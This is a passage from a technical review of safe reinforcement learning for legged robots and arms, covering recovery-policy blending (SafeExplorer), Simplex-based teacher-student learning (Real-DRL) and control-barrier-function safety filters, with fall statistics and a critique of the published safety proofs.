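The policy learns to lean less without information about the recovery policy's actions. If recoveries succeeded only half the time, the slope would be $-5.5$, and the update would more strongly discourage leaning.

The usual correction for data from another policy is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded action's contribution by $\pi_\theta(u|s)/\mu(u|s)$. This fails when the recovery policy is deterministic. For example, the recovery policy might always output 0.8, while the learned policy's actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned policy's probability density at 0.8 is about 0.22. If the recovery policy's actions varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, its density there would be about 4, and the weight would be 0.056. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight would be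 0.0056. With no variation, the recovery policy has no density, so the weight is undefined and clipping extreme weights doesn't help. The data also contain only one action for each such state, so reweighting can't estimate what other actions would have done.

Random variation in the recovery policy makes the weights defined, but the estimate is generally still biased. The weights add a term for actions that the learned policy would have taken outside the safe region, where the blend never uses that policy. In a test on the Ant, a simulated four-legged body with eight joints, clipped weights gave a 40% lower return than the masked gradient. On HalfCheetah, the two-dimensional runner, the difference was within the noise.

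The theorem requires a switch that depends only on the state and doesn't change with $\theta$. This requirement excludes Recovery RL's switch and most projection filters, because both depend on the proposed action. It also excludes Yang and colleagues' forecast test, because the forecast changes whenever the learned policy does.

### What reduced the falls

The researchers' ablation shows that an unbiased gradient of the return doesn't guarantee fewer falls. The final method adds two other parts to the mask. The first replaces the critic's estimates during a recovery with values computed from the outcome. A successful recovery of $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$ times the critic's estimate for the state in which the learned policy resumes control. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the Ant's average recovery of 159 steps, that is about a fifth of the estimate. The second trains the learned policy to imitate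 the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

The table gives average falls during training.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled data, no mask | 165 | 4,505 | 2,844 |
| Mask only | 306 | 50,011 | 972 |
| Mask and computed values | 73 | 35,481 | 926 |
| Mask, computed values and imitation | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On the Ant, the mask alone increased falls elevenfold, and imitation then reduced them by a factor of about 40. The mask removes bias, but it also leaves the policy without direct training on how to act outside the safe region. The middle two rows of the table are averages over five runs, and the other rows are averages over ten. A later set of ten runs of the third version averaged 243 falls on HalfCheetah instead of 73, so small differences in the table mean little.

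The main comparison used ten runs of each method, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and the Ant and 16 million on the Go1. Two of the competing methods use only the data handling from Recovery RL and from Yang and colleagues' method, not their switching rules.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL's data handling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
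| Yang and colleagues' data handling | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| PPO's falls divided by SafeExplorer's | 255 | 43 | 21 |

The ratios in the last row have 95% intervals of 148 to 491, 27 to 79 and 18 to 25. They are large partly because PPO is penalized for falls only through lost return. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which use no recovery policy, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, and CPO also did on the Ant. SafeExplorer's advantage over them on those two robots is its higher return. On the Ant, for example, its return was 2,698, compared with 1,153 for CPO. SafeExplorer's clearest safety advantage is on the Go1, where it had less than half as many falls as the next best method.

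The HalfCheetah ratio is also unstable. A separate batch of ten runs with the same settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15.3, which would reduce the ratio from 255 to 118. In another batch, a larger safe region made the recovery policy intervene later, and the ratio was about 34. With a much larger safe region on the Go1, the recovery policy almost never intervened, and the ratio fell from 21 to 1.6.

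### Switching the recovery policy off

As in the filtered drone experiments, a low number of falls during training doesn't show that the learned policy is safe on its own. Two rates help to check whether it is. The recovery rate, $\alpha$, is the share of steps that the blend spends outside the safe region, where the recovery policy acts. The out-of-region rate, $\beta$, is the share of steps that the learned policy would spend outside the region if it ran alone. Only $\alpha$ can be measured during training, because the learned policy never runs alone there. The researchers measured $\beta$ by testing the final learned policies with the recovery policy switched off.

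| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, $\alpha$ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.048 |
| Out-of-region rate, $\beta$ | below 0.00001 | 0.00024 | 0.032 |
| Return with recovery policy | 4,671 | 2,906 | 5,384 |
| Return without it | 4,670 | 2,912 | 4,800 |
| Falls per episode without it | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are uninformative for HalfCheetah. By the end of training, its safe region has grown to include every state short of a fall, so both rates must be zero whatever the policy does. The last row, which shows no falls, is better evidence that this policy can avoid falling on its own.

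A recovery rate can be near zero even if the robot would sometimes fall without the recovery policy. For the Ant, the rate is zero to three decimal places, and switching off the recovery policy doesn't lower the return, but the learned policy then falls about once every eight episodes. The rate is a share of steps, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so such rare falls barely affect it.

On the Go1, 0.39 falls per episode of at most 10 seconds is an average of at least one fall every 26 seconds. During the same batch's training, when the recovery policy was available, the blend fell about once every three minutes on average. In a separate test with a slightly smaller safe region, SafeExplorer's learned policies fell 912 times without recovery, about 18% less than the 1,113 falls for policies trained by plain PPO. During training, plain PPO had 21 times as many falls as SafeExplorer. The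 researchers treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the controller, which is clearly necessary for the Go1.

The theory connects $\beta$ to return but not to falls. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the blend's return and the learned policy's return differ by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is informative only if $\beta$ is below 0.01. The Go1's rate of 0.032 is too high, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee even about its return.

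### When the recovery policy is weak

In SafeExplorer's runs, 8.7% of the Ant's recoveries ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on the Go1. The researchers attribute the Ant's higher rate to training its recovery policy with a penalty on large motor commands, since regaining balance sometimes needs a strong push. They kept this weak policy because real motors also have torque limits.

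Imitating only successful recoveries made the learned policy leave the safe region less often, and the weak recovery policy could prevent a fall after a larger share of those exits. In one run with imitation, the robot left the region 16,366 times, and when the researchers replayed the recovery policy from those exits, it prevented a fall in 91.3% of cases. In a run without imitation, the robot left the region 35,150 times, and the recovery policy prevented a fall in 70.4% of cases. Multiplying exits by failure rates gives about 1,400 falls with imitation and 10,400 without it.

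The researchers tested weak recovery policies more directly on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. They collected 200 states from which an unaided walker would almost always fall, and measured how often each recovery policy returned the walker to the safe region. They then trained blends that differed only in their recovery policy.

| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Return |
|---|---|---|
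| Saves 97% of near-falls | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (plain PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery policy that prevented a fall in 72% of near-falls led to three times as many falls as having no recovery policy. The safe region was small, so the blend used the recovery policy constantly and the learned policy had little chance to learn. The break-even recovery rate is somewhere between 72% and 97%, but the experiment doesn't narrow it further. These percentages are not comparable with the Ant's 91.3%, because most of the Ant's exits were less severe.

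Even the good recovery policy reduced falls only by a factor of four, and it lowered the return by 25%. It also needed a carefully designed trigger. The researchers' first trigger added the walker's height error in metres to its tilt in radians, as on the other robots. A walker whose legs gave way could hit the ground before this sum exceeded the growing radius, and in runs with this trigger, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. The researchers fixed this by dividing each error by its value at the point of falling.

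The Go1's formula has the same weakness. When a Go1 sinks to the fall height of 0.22 metres without tilting, its distance from normal standing is only 0.08. The radius passes 0.08 a fifth of the way through training, so after that a fall of this kind wouldn't trigger the recovery policy. The researchers don't report how many Go1 falls happened this way.

### What a fall ratio can promise on hardware

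The researchers state that reducing falls in simulation doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and that SafeExplorer can't replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal safety validation. They present it as a better gradient estimate, not as a method ready for hardware. Unlike a verified safety envelope, its safe region comes with no proof that the robot can recover from the boundary.

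The ratios also apply only when a recovery policy already exists. Training the three recovery policies in simulation caused 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on the Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. If each method trains only once, the Ant falls 37,600 times in total with PPO and $17{,}723+866=18{,}589$ times with SafeExplorer.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio without the recovery policy's own training | 255 | 43 | 21 |
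| Ratio with it, one training run | 21.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Ratio with it, shared by 40 runs | 200 | 29 | 18 |

Reusing the recovery policy reduces the training needed if it works equally well for each new task. Training it in simulation, as Yang and colleagues did with theirs, would also avoid physical falls, but the policy would still have to work when transferred to a real robot.

That requirement is the main reason a simulated ratio may not carry over. Suppose a learned policy without protection falls 1,000 times in training, and a blend calls its recovery policy 10,000 times with a failure rate of 1%. The blend falls 100 times, so the ratio of unprotected falls to blend falls is 10. If slow motors or a slippery floor raise the recovery policy's failure rate to 10%, the blend also falls 1,000 times and loses its advantage, even though the unprotected policy falls no more often than before.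 The Walker2D result suggests the blend could do even worse, and Yang and colleagues' learned recovery policy worked less well on the A1 than their model predictive controller.

The absolute number of falls matters too. SafeExplorer's 830 falls on the Go1 correspond to 44 hours of robot time, or about 19 falls an hour. Even if the ratio of 21 held exactly on hardware, few laboratories could accept that many falls, whatever each one costs in repairs. Yang and colleagues' robot fell four times in 102 minutes of data, but its policies adjusted a gait that a model-based controller already produced. SafeExplorer's Go1 policy had to learn where to move every joint.

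The researchers recommend testing a recovery policy on near-falls before any task training begins. The same test would be valuable on a real robot, but the robot would fall each time a recovery failed. In 200 trials, a robot whose policy recovers from 97% of near-falls would fall about six times, and one whose policy recovers from 72% would fall 56 times.

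## Learning on the real robot under a model-based controller

An engineer who has equations for the robot's motion can calculate in advance which states a simple controller can recover from, without testing it on near-falls. The Simplex architecture uses such a calculation to protect an untrusted controller. Real-DRL uses this architecture to let a four-legged robot keep learning after it leaves the simulator. Training on the physical robot removes the reality gap for the learned policy, but the safe policy still depends on a model.

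### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is older than deep reinforcement learning; *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 1997. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. In Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the simple controller performs a predefined roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, which lets that controller act most of the time.

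The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, keeps the system within its limits and in recoverable states from then on. Both the monitor and the simple controller also have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes either of them, which removes the protection no matter how good the safety proof is.

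### A safety envelope in two dimensions

Let $s$ be the difference between the robot's state and its target. A safety envelope is a set of states

$$\{s : s^\top P s \le 1\},$$

where the matrix $P$ makes $s^\top P s$ positive for every nonzero $s$. With two state variables, the envelope is an ellipse.

Real-DRL's physical robot has to keep its height within 12 centimetres of the target and its forward speed within 0.6 metres a second. The largest ellipse inside those limits uses

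$$V(s) = s^\top P s = \left(\frac{\Delta h}{0.12}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta v}{0.6}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta h$ and $\Delta v$ are the errors in height and speed. Suppose that the safe policy takes over when $V$ reaches 0.65.

| Height error | Speed error | $V$ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0.30 m/s | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | Learned policy |
| 8 cm | 0.36 m/s | 0.44 + 0.36 = 0.80 | Safe policy |
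| 11 cm | 0.50 m/s | 0.84 + 0.69 = 1.53 | Safe policy, too late for the guarantee |

The last state is within both limits but outside the envelope, because an ellipse excludes the corners where several errors are large at once.

The threshold is below 1 because the monitor checks the state only once per control step. A robot sinking at 0.6 metres per second drops 2 centimetres in a 1/30-second step, so it could go from 11 to 13 centimetres too low between two checks.

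Proving that the robot can recover takes both an ellipse that fits inside the limits and a safe policy that keeps $V$ from growing past 1. If the policy cuts $V$ by at least 10% per step, a robot at 0.80 goes to at most 0.72, then 0.65 and then 0.59, which brings it back under the threshold within a tenth of a second. Engineers get this property by calculating $P$ and the safe policy together from the robot's equations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* identifies this description of the recoverable region as the limiting factor in designing a safe switch.

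### Student, teacher and trigger

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used such an envelope to protect a policy that had trained in a simulator and continued learning on a real robot. When $V$ reached the threshold, a model-based teacher took over for ten steps, and its actions replaced the policy's in the training data.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) changes the switch and how the learned policy, or student, uses the teacher's data. It also allows learning from scratch. The student trains with an algorithm such as DDPG. On the four-legged robots, it outputs six accelerations for the body. On the physical one, a model predictive controller handles the basic motion of the legs, so, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the student doesn't have to learn how to walk. In one version, the student also uses residual reinforcement learning, with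 a fixed model-based command as the base action.

The trigger compares each state variable with a fraction $\eta$ of its limit. At $\eta=0.6$, the teacher takes over when the height error reaches 7.2 centimetres or the speed error reaches 0.36 metres a second. It returns control when every error is back below its threshold. The gap between the thresholds and the limits allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving.

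At takeover, the teacher updates a linear model of the robot from the current state $s(k)$ and sets a goal part of the way back to the target, $s^*=\chi s(k)$. It then computes a feedback rule $u_S = F(s-s^*)$. With $\chi=0.3$, a robot that is 7.2 centimetres too low gets a goal 2.2 centimetres below its target height. For the four-legged robots, the model update accounts only for how the body is tilted and turned. The model omits friction and terrain, so ice underfoot appears as model error.

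The student and the teacher store their experience in separate buffers. Each record contains the action that the robot executed, so nobody relabels data as in Recovery RL. At every update, the share of the training batch that comes from the teacher's buffer is

$$\min\{1,\ \rho_1 V(s)+\rho_2\}.$$

Real-DRL uses the largest ellipse inside the limits only in this formula, which is meant to increase training on rare, dangerous situations when the robot is in danger. The published settings produce very different mixtures. On the simulated cart-pole, $\rho_1=10$ and $\rho_2=0.1$, so the whole batch comes from the teacher once $V$ reaches 0.09. On the simulated four-legged robot, $\rho_1=0.01$ and $\rho_2=0.05$, so the teacher's share rises only from 5% at the target to 6% at the edge of the ellipse.

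### The physical A1

Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with Phy-DRL, an earlier residual method, on a Unitree A1 robot walking indoors in 15-second episodes. Phy-DRL had trained in simulation with random friction and random delays. One copy then ran on the robot without further training, and another continued learning there without a teacher.

The published measurements are plots of the robot's height against its forward speed. From these plots and a video, Mao and colleagues conclude that the simulator-trained policy could not keep the real robot safe and that Real-DRL always did. They do not report a failure rate or the number of runs, falls or exits from the safety limits. The limits cover only height and forward speed, while Yang and colleagues' trigger also included roll and pitch.

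The comparison also changes both the commanded speed and the setting, from 0.6 metres a second in the simulator to 0.35 on the robot. Mao and colleagues changed the speed to make the test harder, so the simulator-trained policy may have failed partly because of the new command. They didn't report a run of the teacher alone on the A1, or a simulated run under the same conditions.

Two other hardware results appear only on video. In the first, Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 and found that by episode 20, after 300 seconds of practice, the student had learned to walk safely. In the second, the robot withstood three combinations of disturbances, which included a kick, a sideways push, a payload of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back, random changes to the student's commands and a real denial-of-service fault in its computing platform. The platform fault matters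 most for a Simplex design because a stalled teacher can't protect the robot, but Mao and colleagues don't report whether the fault delayed the teacher.

### The simulated Go2

The second platform was a Unitree Go2 in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator. The robot had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with obstacles and unexpected ice. Real-DRL learned from scratch, and Mao and colleagues tested every controller after 4,500 training episodes.

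| Controller | Fell | Collided | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (safety in the reward only) | Yes | No | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | No | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Yes | No | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | No | Yes | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's teacher alone | No | No | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | No | No | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher was already safe by itself, so the learned policy's contribution was an 18% shorter trip that used 19% less energy. Runtime assurance and neural Simplex also pair a learned policy with a model-based backup, but their models stay fixed. Both failed, which is consistent with Mao and colleagues' claim that the model needs updating. But the table lists only one outcome per controller and omits the number of runs, so any of these outcomes could be luck.

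A separate video compares two versions of the teacher on ground covered in stones, one with an updated model and one with a fixed model. Only the version with the updated model kept the robot safe. Mao and colleagues' project page lists this test under the Go2, not the physical A1.

The safety limits for the Go2 are very loose. They allow a height error of 0.6 metres, but the robot is only about 0.4 metres tall, so it could drop to the ground without breaking that limit. Falls and collisions are therefore better measures here than how often the robot exceeds the limits.

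### The simulated cart-pole

Mao and colleagues used OpenAI Gym's cart-pole to test parts of the method separately. Random disturbances affected the student's commands and the friction.

To test the batch formula, they trained students in a world where 90% of the cases were familiar and 10% unusual. They then switched off the teacher and tested the students on the unusual cases from five starting states. The student trained with the formula stayed within the limits much better than one trained from a single mixed buffer. The evidence is again a set of plots, with no count of how often the students left the limits. At this setting the formula fills almost every batch with the teacher's data, so the result is weak evidence about the Go2, where that share was 5% to 6%.

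In another test, a student that could learn from the teacher's records as well as its own reached a higher reward sooner than one that could use only its own. Both had the same total buffer size. Each student's score was its reward per step while it was in control, averaged over five starting states.

The teacher rarely acted after episode 50. The student already kept the cart and pole within the limits in episode 5 with the teacher off, and by episode 50 it brought them closer to the target. The cart-pole is the only one of the three platforms with a published curve of how often the teacher acts.

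### Which model errors the proof allows

Let $e=s-s^*$ be the distance from the teacher's goal. The robot moves according to

$$e(t+1) = (A+BF)\,e(t) + h(t),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the teacher's model and $h$ is everything the model gets wrong in one step. The proof assumes that $h^\top P_k h \le \kappa$ throughout a patch around the goal. The patch extends a fraction $\theta$ of the safety limits in each direction, and the teacher calculates $F$ and $P_k$ at takeover. With $V_k=e^\top P_k e$, the proof gives

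$$V_k(t+1) < \alpha V_k(t) + \left(1+\frac{1}{\phi}\right)\kappa,$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of $V_k$ that can remain after one step, and $\phi$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. On the A1, $\alpha=0.9$, $\phi=0.15$ and $\kappa=0.01$, so each step leaves at most $0.9V_k+0.077$. A value below 1 stays below 1, which keeps the robot in the patch. The errors never vanish, though, because the bound settles at $0.077/0.1\approx0.77$.

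These settings allow only small model errors. With $\theta=0.3$, the patch extends 3.6 centimetres in height and 0.18 metres a second in speed. With $\kappa=0.01$, the error per step can be at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or a tenth, of those extents, which is 3.6 millimetres in height and 1.8 centimetres a second in speed. For a 12.7-kilogram robot at 30 steps a second, an unexpected forward push of about 7 newtons, the weight of a 0.7-kilogram object, reaches the limit on speed error, and most kicks would exceed it.

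Mao and colleagues chose $\kappa=0.01$ for the A1 and report no measurement to support it, whereas Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, in their Crazyflie experiments, recorded the mismatch between model and drone before they set a bound. The argument that the A1 stays in the patch no longer holds once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.013, which corresponds to model errors only 14% larger than assumed.

The proof has two further conditions on the settings. The patch must extend as far as the state where the teacher takes over, so $(1-\chi)\eta<\theta$. The remaining error must also be small enough for the robot to return to the student's region, which requires

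$$\frac{(1+1/\phi)\,\kappa}{1-\alpha} < \left(\frac{(1-\chi)\eta}{\theta}\right)^2.$$

Mao and colleagues state that their settings satisfy both, but the published numbers do so only for the cart-pole. For the A1, they report an $\eta$ of 0.6 for the teacher's calculation and 0.3 for the student's region.

| Platform | Takeover to goal | Reach of patch | Remaining error | Must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
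| A1, η = 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.96 |
| A1, η = 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Go2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| Cart-pole | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

On the A1 with $\eta=0.6$, the teacher takes over when the robot is 5.0 centimetres from the teacher's goal. The proof covers only a patch that extends 3.6 centimetres, so the robot starts outside it. With $\eta=0.3$ the robot starts inside the patch, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the teacher will ever hand back control. It would if $\kappa$ had a bound of 0.0064 or less.

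Another published condition rules out even the cart-pole's settings. To show that the robot starts inside the teacher's ellipse, the theorem requires $Q_k - n\,\mathrm{diag}(s(k))^2$ to be positive definite, where $Q_k=P_k^{-1}$ and $n$ is the number of state variables. Keeping the ellipse inside the patch puts an upper bound on $Q_k$, and both requirements can hold at takeover only if $\theta>\eta\sqrt{n}$. For the cart-pole, $n=4$ and $\eta=0.7$, so $\theta$ would have to exceed 1.4, but it must be less than 1. Since the controller did run, the software probably used different conditions. A weaker requirement would also be enough for the proof. As published, though, the theorem covers none of the three experiments, so the evidence for safety is how the robots behaved in them.

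### When the bound is wrong

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on model error may not hold in difficult environments. The teacher therefore estimates the error at each step by comparing the measured state with the model's prediction. If the estimate exceeds $\kappa$, the teacher adds a correction meant to cancel the error.

No theorem covers this correction. It assumes that the next error will resemble the last one, which is reasonable for a steady slope but not for a kick. It can directly cancel errors only in the body's linear and angular speeds, because the model's six commands don't affect height or tilt within the same step. The proof that the teacher respects its action limits also leaves out the correction. As published, the formula has the wrong sign, probably because of a misprint, and would push the robot further in the direction of the error.

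Slow computation is another risk. Mao and colleagues' solver took 14 milliseconds to solve the matrix inequalities for the Go2 on a desktop computer, 36 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. A control step lasts 33 milliseconds, so a Raspberry Pi would deliver the teacher's feedback rule more than four steps after reading the state. The theorem doesn't account for this delay, and the only protection is the margin between the trigger and the safety limits.

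## One safety filter in simulation and on an arm and a humanoid

Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL's teacher on a real robot but didn't report how often the robot left its limits. Such counts exist for Acc-CBF-QP, a safety filter that corrects a learned policy's motor torques at every control step. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tests the filter on a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints and a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19. The filter works on a policy that has finished training, so engineers can change the limits without retraining it.

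### From a speed limit to a barrier

A control barrier function turns a limit on the robot's state into a limit on its commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The robot stays in the set if its controller always keeps

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it has to fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If noise or a model error pushes the robot outside, the same rule brings it back.

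For a joint with speed $v$ and speed limit $v_{\max}$, Muraccioli and colleagues use $h = v_{\max}-v$ and $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$. Since $\dot h$ is then minus the joint's acceleration $a$, the rule becomes

$$a \le \lambda\,(v_{\max}-v).$$

Suppose the limit is 2 radians per second and $\lambda$ is 10 per second. A joint turning at 1 rad/s may accelerate at up to 10 rad/s², and one turning at 1.9 rad/s at up to 1 rad/s². At 2.1 rad/s, the joint has to slow down at 1 rad/s² or more.

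A limit on joint position needs earlier braking, because a moving joint can't stop at once. For a joint at angle $q$, the rule is

$$a \le -\lambda v + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_{\max}-q),$$

where $\zeta\ge1$ controls the damping. With $\lambda=10$ and $\zeta=1$, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit has to brake if it is moving faster than 0.25 rad/s. The filter prevents self-collisions with the same rule, applied to the distance between two parts of the body. Torque limits need no barrier function because torque is the command itself.

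### The quadratic program and its two objectives

The learned policy outputs a target position for each joint. A simple controller converts these targets into torques, acting like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target and a damper that slows it down. The filter takes these torques, $\tau_L$, as the policy's proposal.

The filter then searches over joint accelerations. For a set of accelerations $a$, its model of the robot gives the torques needed to produce them:

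$$\tau(a) = Ma + D.$$

The matrix $M$ describes the robot's inertia, and $D$ covers gravity, the effects of the current motion and an estimate of outside forces. Every limit is a linear inequality in $a$, so the search is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared error under linear constraints. On the H1, the whole calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds of each 2.5-millisecond control step.

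Muraccioli and colleagues tried two errors to minimise:

$$\|\tau(a)-\tau_L\|^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|a-a_L\|^2, \quad a_L = M^{-1}(\tau_L-D).$$

The torque objective keeps the torques close to the policy's proposal, and the acceleration objective keeps the resulting motion close to what the proposal would have produced. The two agree when no limit is active. They can differ otherwise, because a torque at one joint also moves the others. In an invented two-joint robot with

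$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

suppose that the policy's torques would accelerate joint 1 at 4 and leave joint 2 at rest, but a limit allows joint 1 only 3. The acceleration objective chooses accelerations of $(3, 0)$, which changes the torques by $(-2,-1)$. The torque objective chooses $(3, 1.5)$. Joint 2 now moves when the policy wanted it still, but the torques change by only $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

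The table gives the average size of the filter's changes on the H1, over all joints together.

| Objective | Torque change, simulated | Torque change, real | Acceleration change, simulated | Acceleration change, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 2.1 Nm | 2.6 Nm | 546 rad/s² | 705 rad/s² |
| Acceleration | 7.4 Nm | 12.4 Nm | 468 rad/s² | 699 rad/s² |

The acceleration objective changed accelerations 14% less than the torque objective in simulation, but only 1% less on the real robot. The acceleration objective's target $a_L$ depends on the inverse of $M$, so errors in the model affect the target as well as the limits. The acceleration figures are large mainly because accelerations spike briefly when a foot hits the ground.

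### The arm

For the Kinova arm, Muraccioli and colleagues used a publicly available reaching policy trained without safety constraints. The policy output targets 100 times a second, and the filter ran 1,000 times a second.

The first experiment tested whether the filter interfered with normal work. The arm moved between two targets 200 millimetres apart for ten cycles, with and without the filter. The filtered paths differed from the policy's average path by about as much as the unfiltered paths did. A statistical test with a tolerance of 0.5 millimetres found no meaningful loss of accuracy with either objective.

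Next, they replaced the reference posture used to train the policy. Without the filter, the arm exceeded a joint limit and its built-in protection shut it down. With either objective, the filter kept the joint within its limit and prevented a collision. Muraccioli and colleagues conclude that the filter eliminated the arm's violations, but their evidence is a plot of one joint's position. They give no violation rate or number of trials for this test, and no results from a simulated version.

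An arm is also easier to filter than a humanoid because it is bolted down, has a torque sensor in every joint and accepts torque commands directly. The experiments used the torque controller from an earlier paper, *Demonstrating a Control Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction Toward Industrial Applications* (Muraccioli, Celerier and colleagues, 2025). In 30 tests in which a 1.25-kilogram weight dropped from the arm's end, the arm moved an average of 3.2 millimetres off target with that controller, compared with 5.6 millimetres with the manufacturer's position control.

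### A humanoid trained to respect its limits

The H1's walking policy had already had safety training, so it provides a stronger baseline than the arm's. Muraccioli and colleagues trained it with Constraints as Terminations, a method from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*. Whenever the simulated robot breaks a constraint, the training algorithm reduces all its rewards from that step onwards by a fraction

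$$p = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot breaks constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest penalty allowed. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 Nm, the largest recent excess is 2 Nm and $p_i^{\max}=0.25$, the robot loses about 6% of its future reward. The episode continues, so the policy can also learn to recover.

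Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on the Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. On simulated flat ground, at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rival training method. On a real obstacle course, the average was also 0.5%, over four training runs and ten attempts at each of four obstacles. The simulated and real trials weren't matched, because the ground was different. In another version, the researchers wrote the walking task as a constraint. The real robot then passed the obstacles more often (91% of attempts instead of 79%), but the time in violation rose to 1.7%.

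A policy trained this way has learned to avoid violations, but nothing checks its commands when it runs. *CBF-RL* (2025) also runs without a check, because it applies barrier functions to a humanoid policy only during training. Acc-CBF-QP checks every command, which allows a direct test of how much a runtime filter adds to safety training.

### Violations on the H1

Muraccioli and colleagues ran the policy alone and with each version of the filter, for about one minute each in simulation and again on the real robot. They commanded zero speed, but the policy made the robot drift instead of walking in place. The table gives violations per second across all joints.

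| Limit | Policy alone: simulated | Policy alone: real | Torque objective: simulated | Torque objective: real | Acceleration objective: simulated | Acceleration objective: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.32 |

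The simulation and hardware trials were nearly matched, with the same controllers, task and limits. With the filter, there were no violations in simulation, but there were 0.80 per second on hardware with the better objective. Without the filter, the safety-trained policy had 10.04 violations per second on hardware, so the filter reduced them by 92%.

Torque violations account for 97% of that reduction. The filter can guarantee the torque limit even with a poor model, because it limits the command directly. Clipping each torque at its limit would give the same guarantee. Muraccioli and colleagues included clipping in their simulated survival tests but not in the hardware runs, so the 92% reduction isn't evidence that the quadratic program does better than clipping.

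The evidence on velocity is much weaker. Over one minute, the hardware rates correspond to about 63 violations for the policy alone, 48 with the torque objective and 79 with the acceleration objective. Even if the violations were independent, each filtered count would be less than one and a half standard errors from the unfiltered one. They were probably not independent, since one bad step can affect several joints. The hardware runs therefore don't show that the filter reduced velocity violations. The baseline is also at a disadvantage, because its training covered limits on position, torque and ankle collisions, but not velocity.

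The zeros for velocity in simulation are uninformative too, because the policy never exceeded a velocity limit there even without the filter. The simulated runs tested only the torque limit, but every violation that remained on hardware with the filter was of the velocity limit. The simulated results alone gave no sign of this problem. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies barrier functions to a learned policy for another Unitree humanoid, the G1, and all its experiments are in simulation.

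### Why the velocity guarantee weakens

The barrier rule limits the acceleration that the filter plans, but the limit on speed depends on the acceleration that the joint actually has. Let $x=v-v_{\max}$ be the joint's excess speed. The planned acceleration is at most $-\lambda x$. If the actual acceleration can be higher by up to $\delta$, then

$$\dot x \le -\lambda x + \delta.$$

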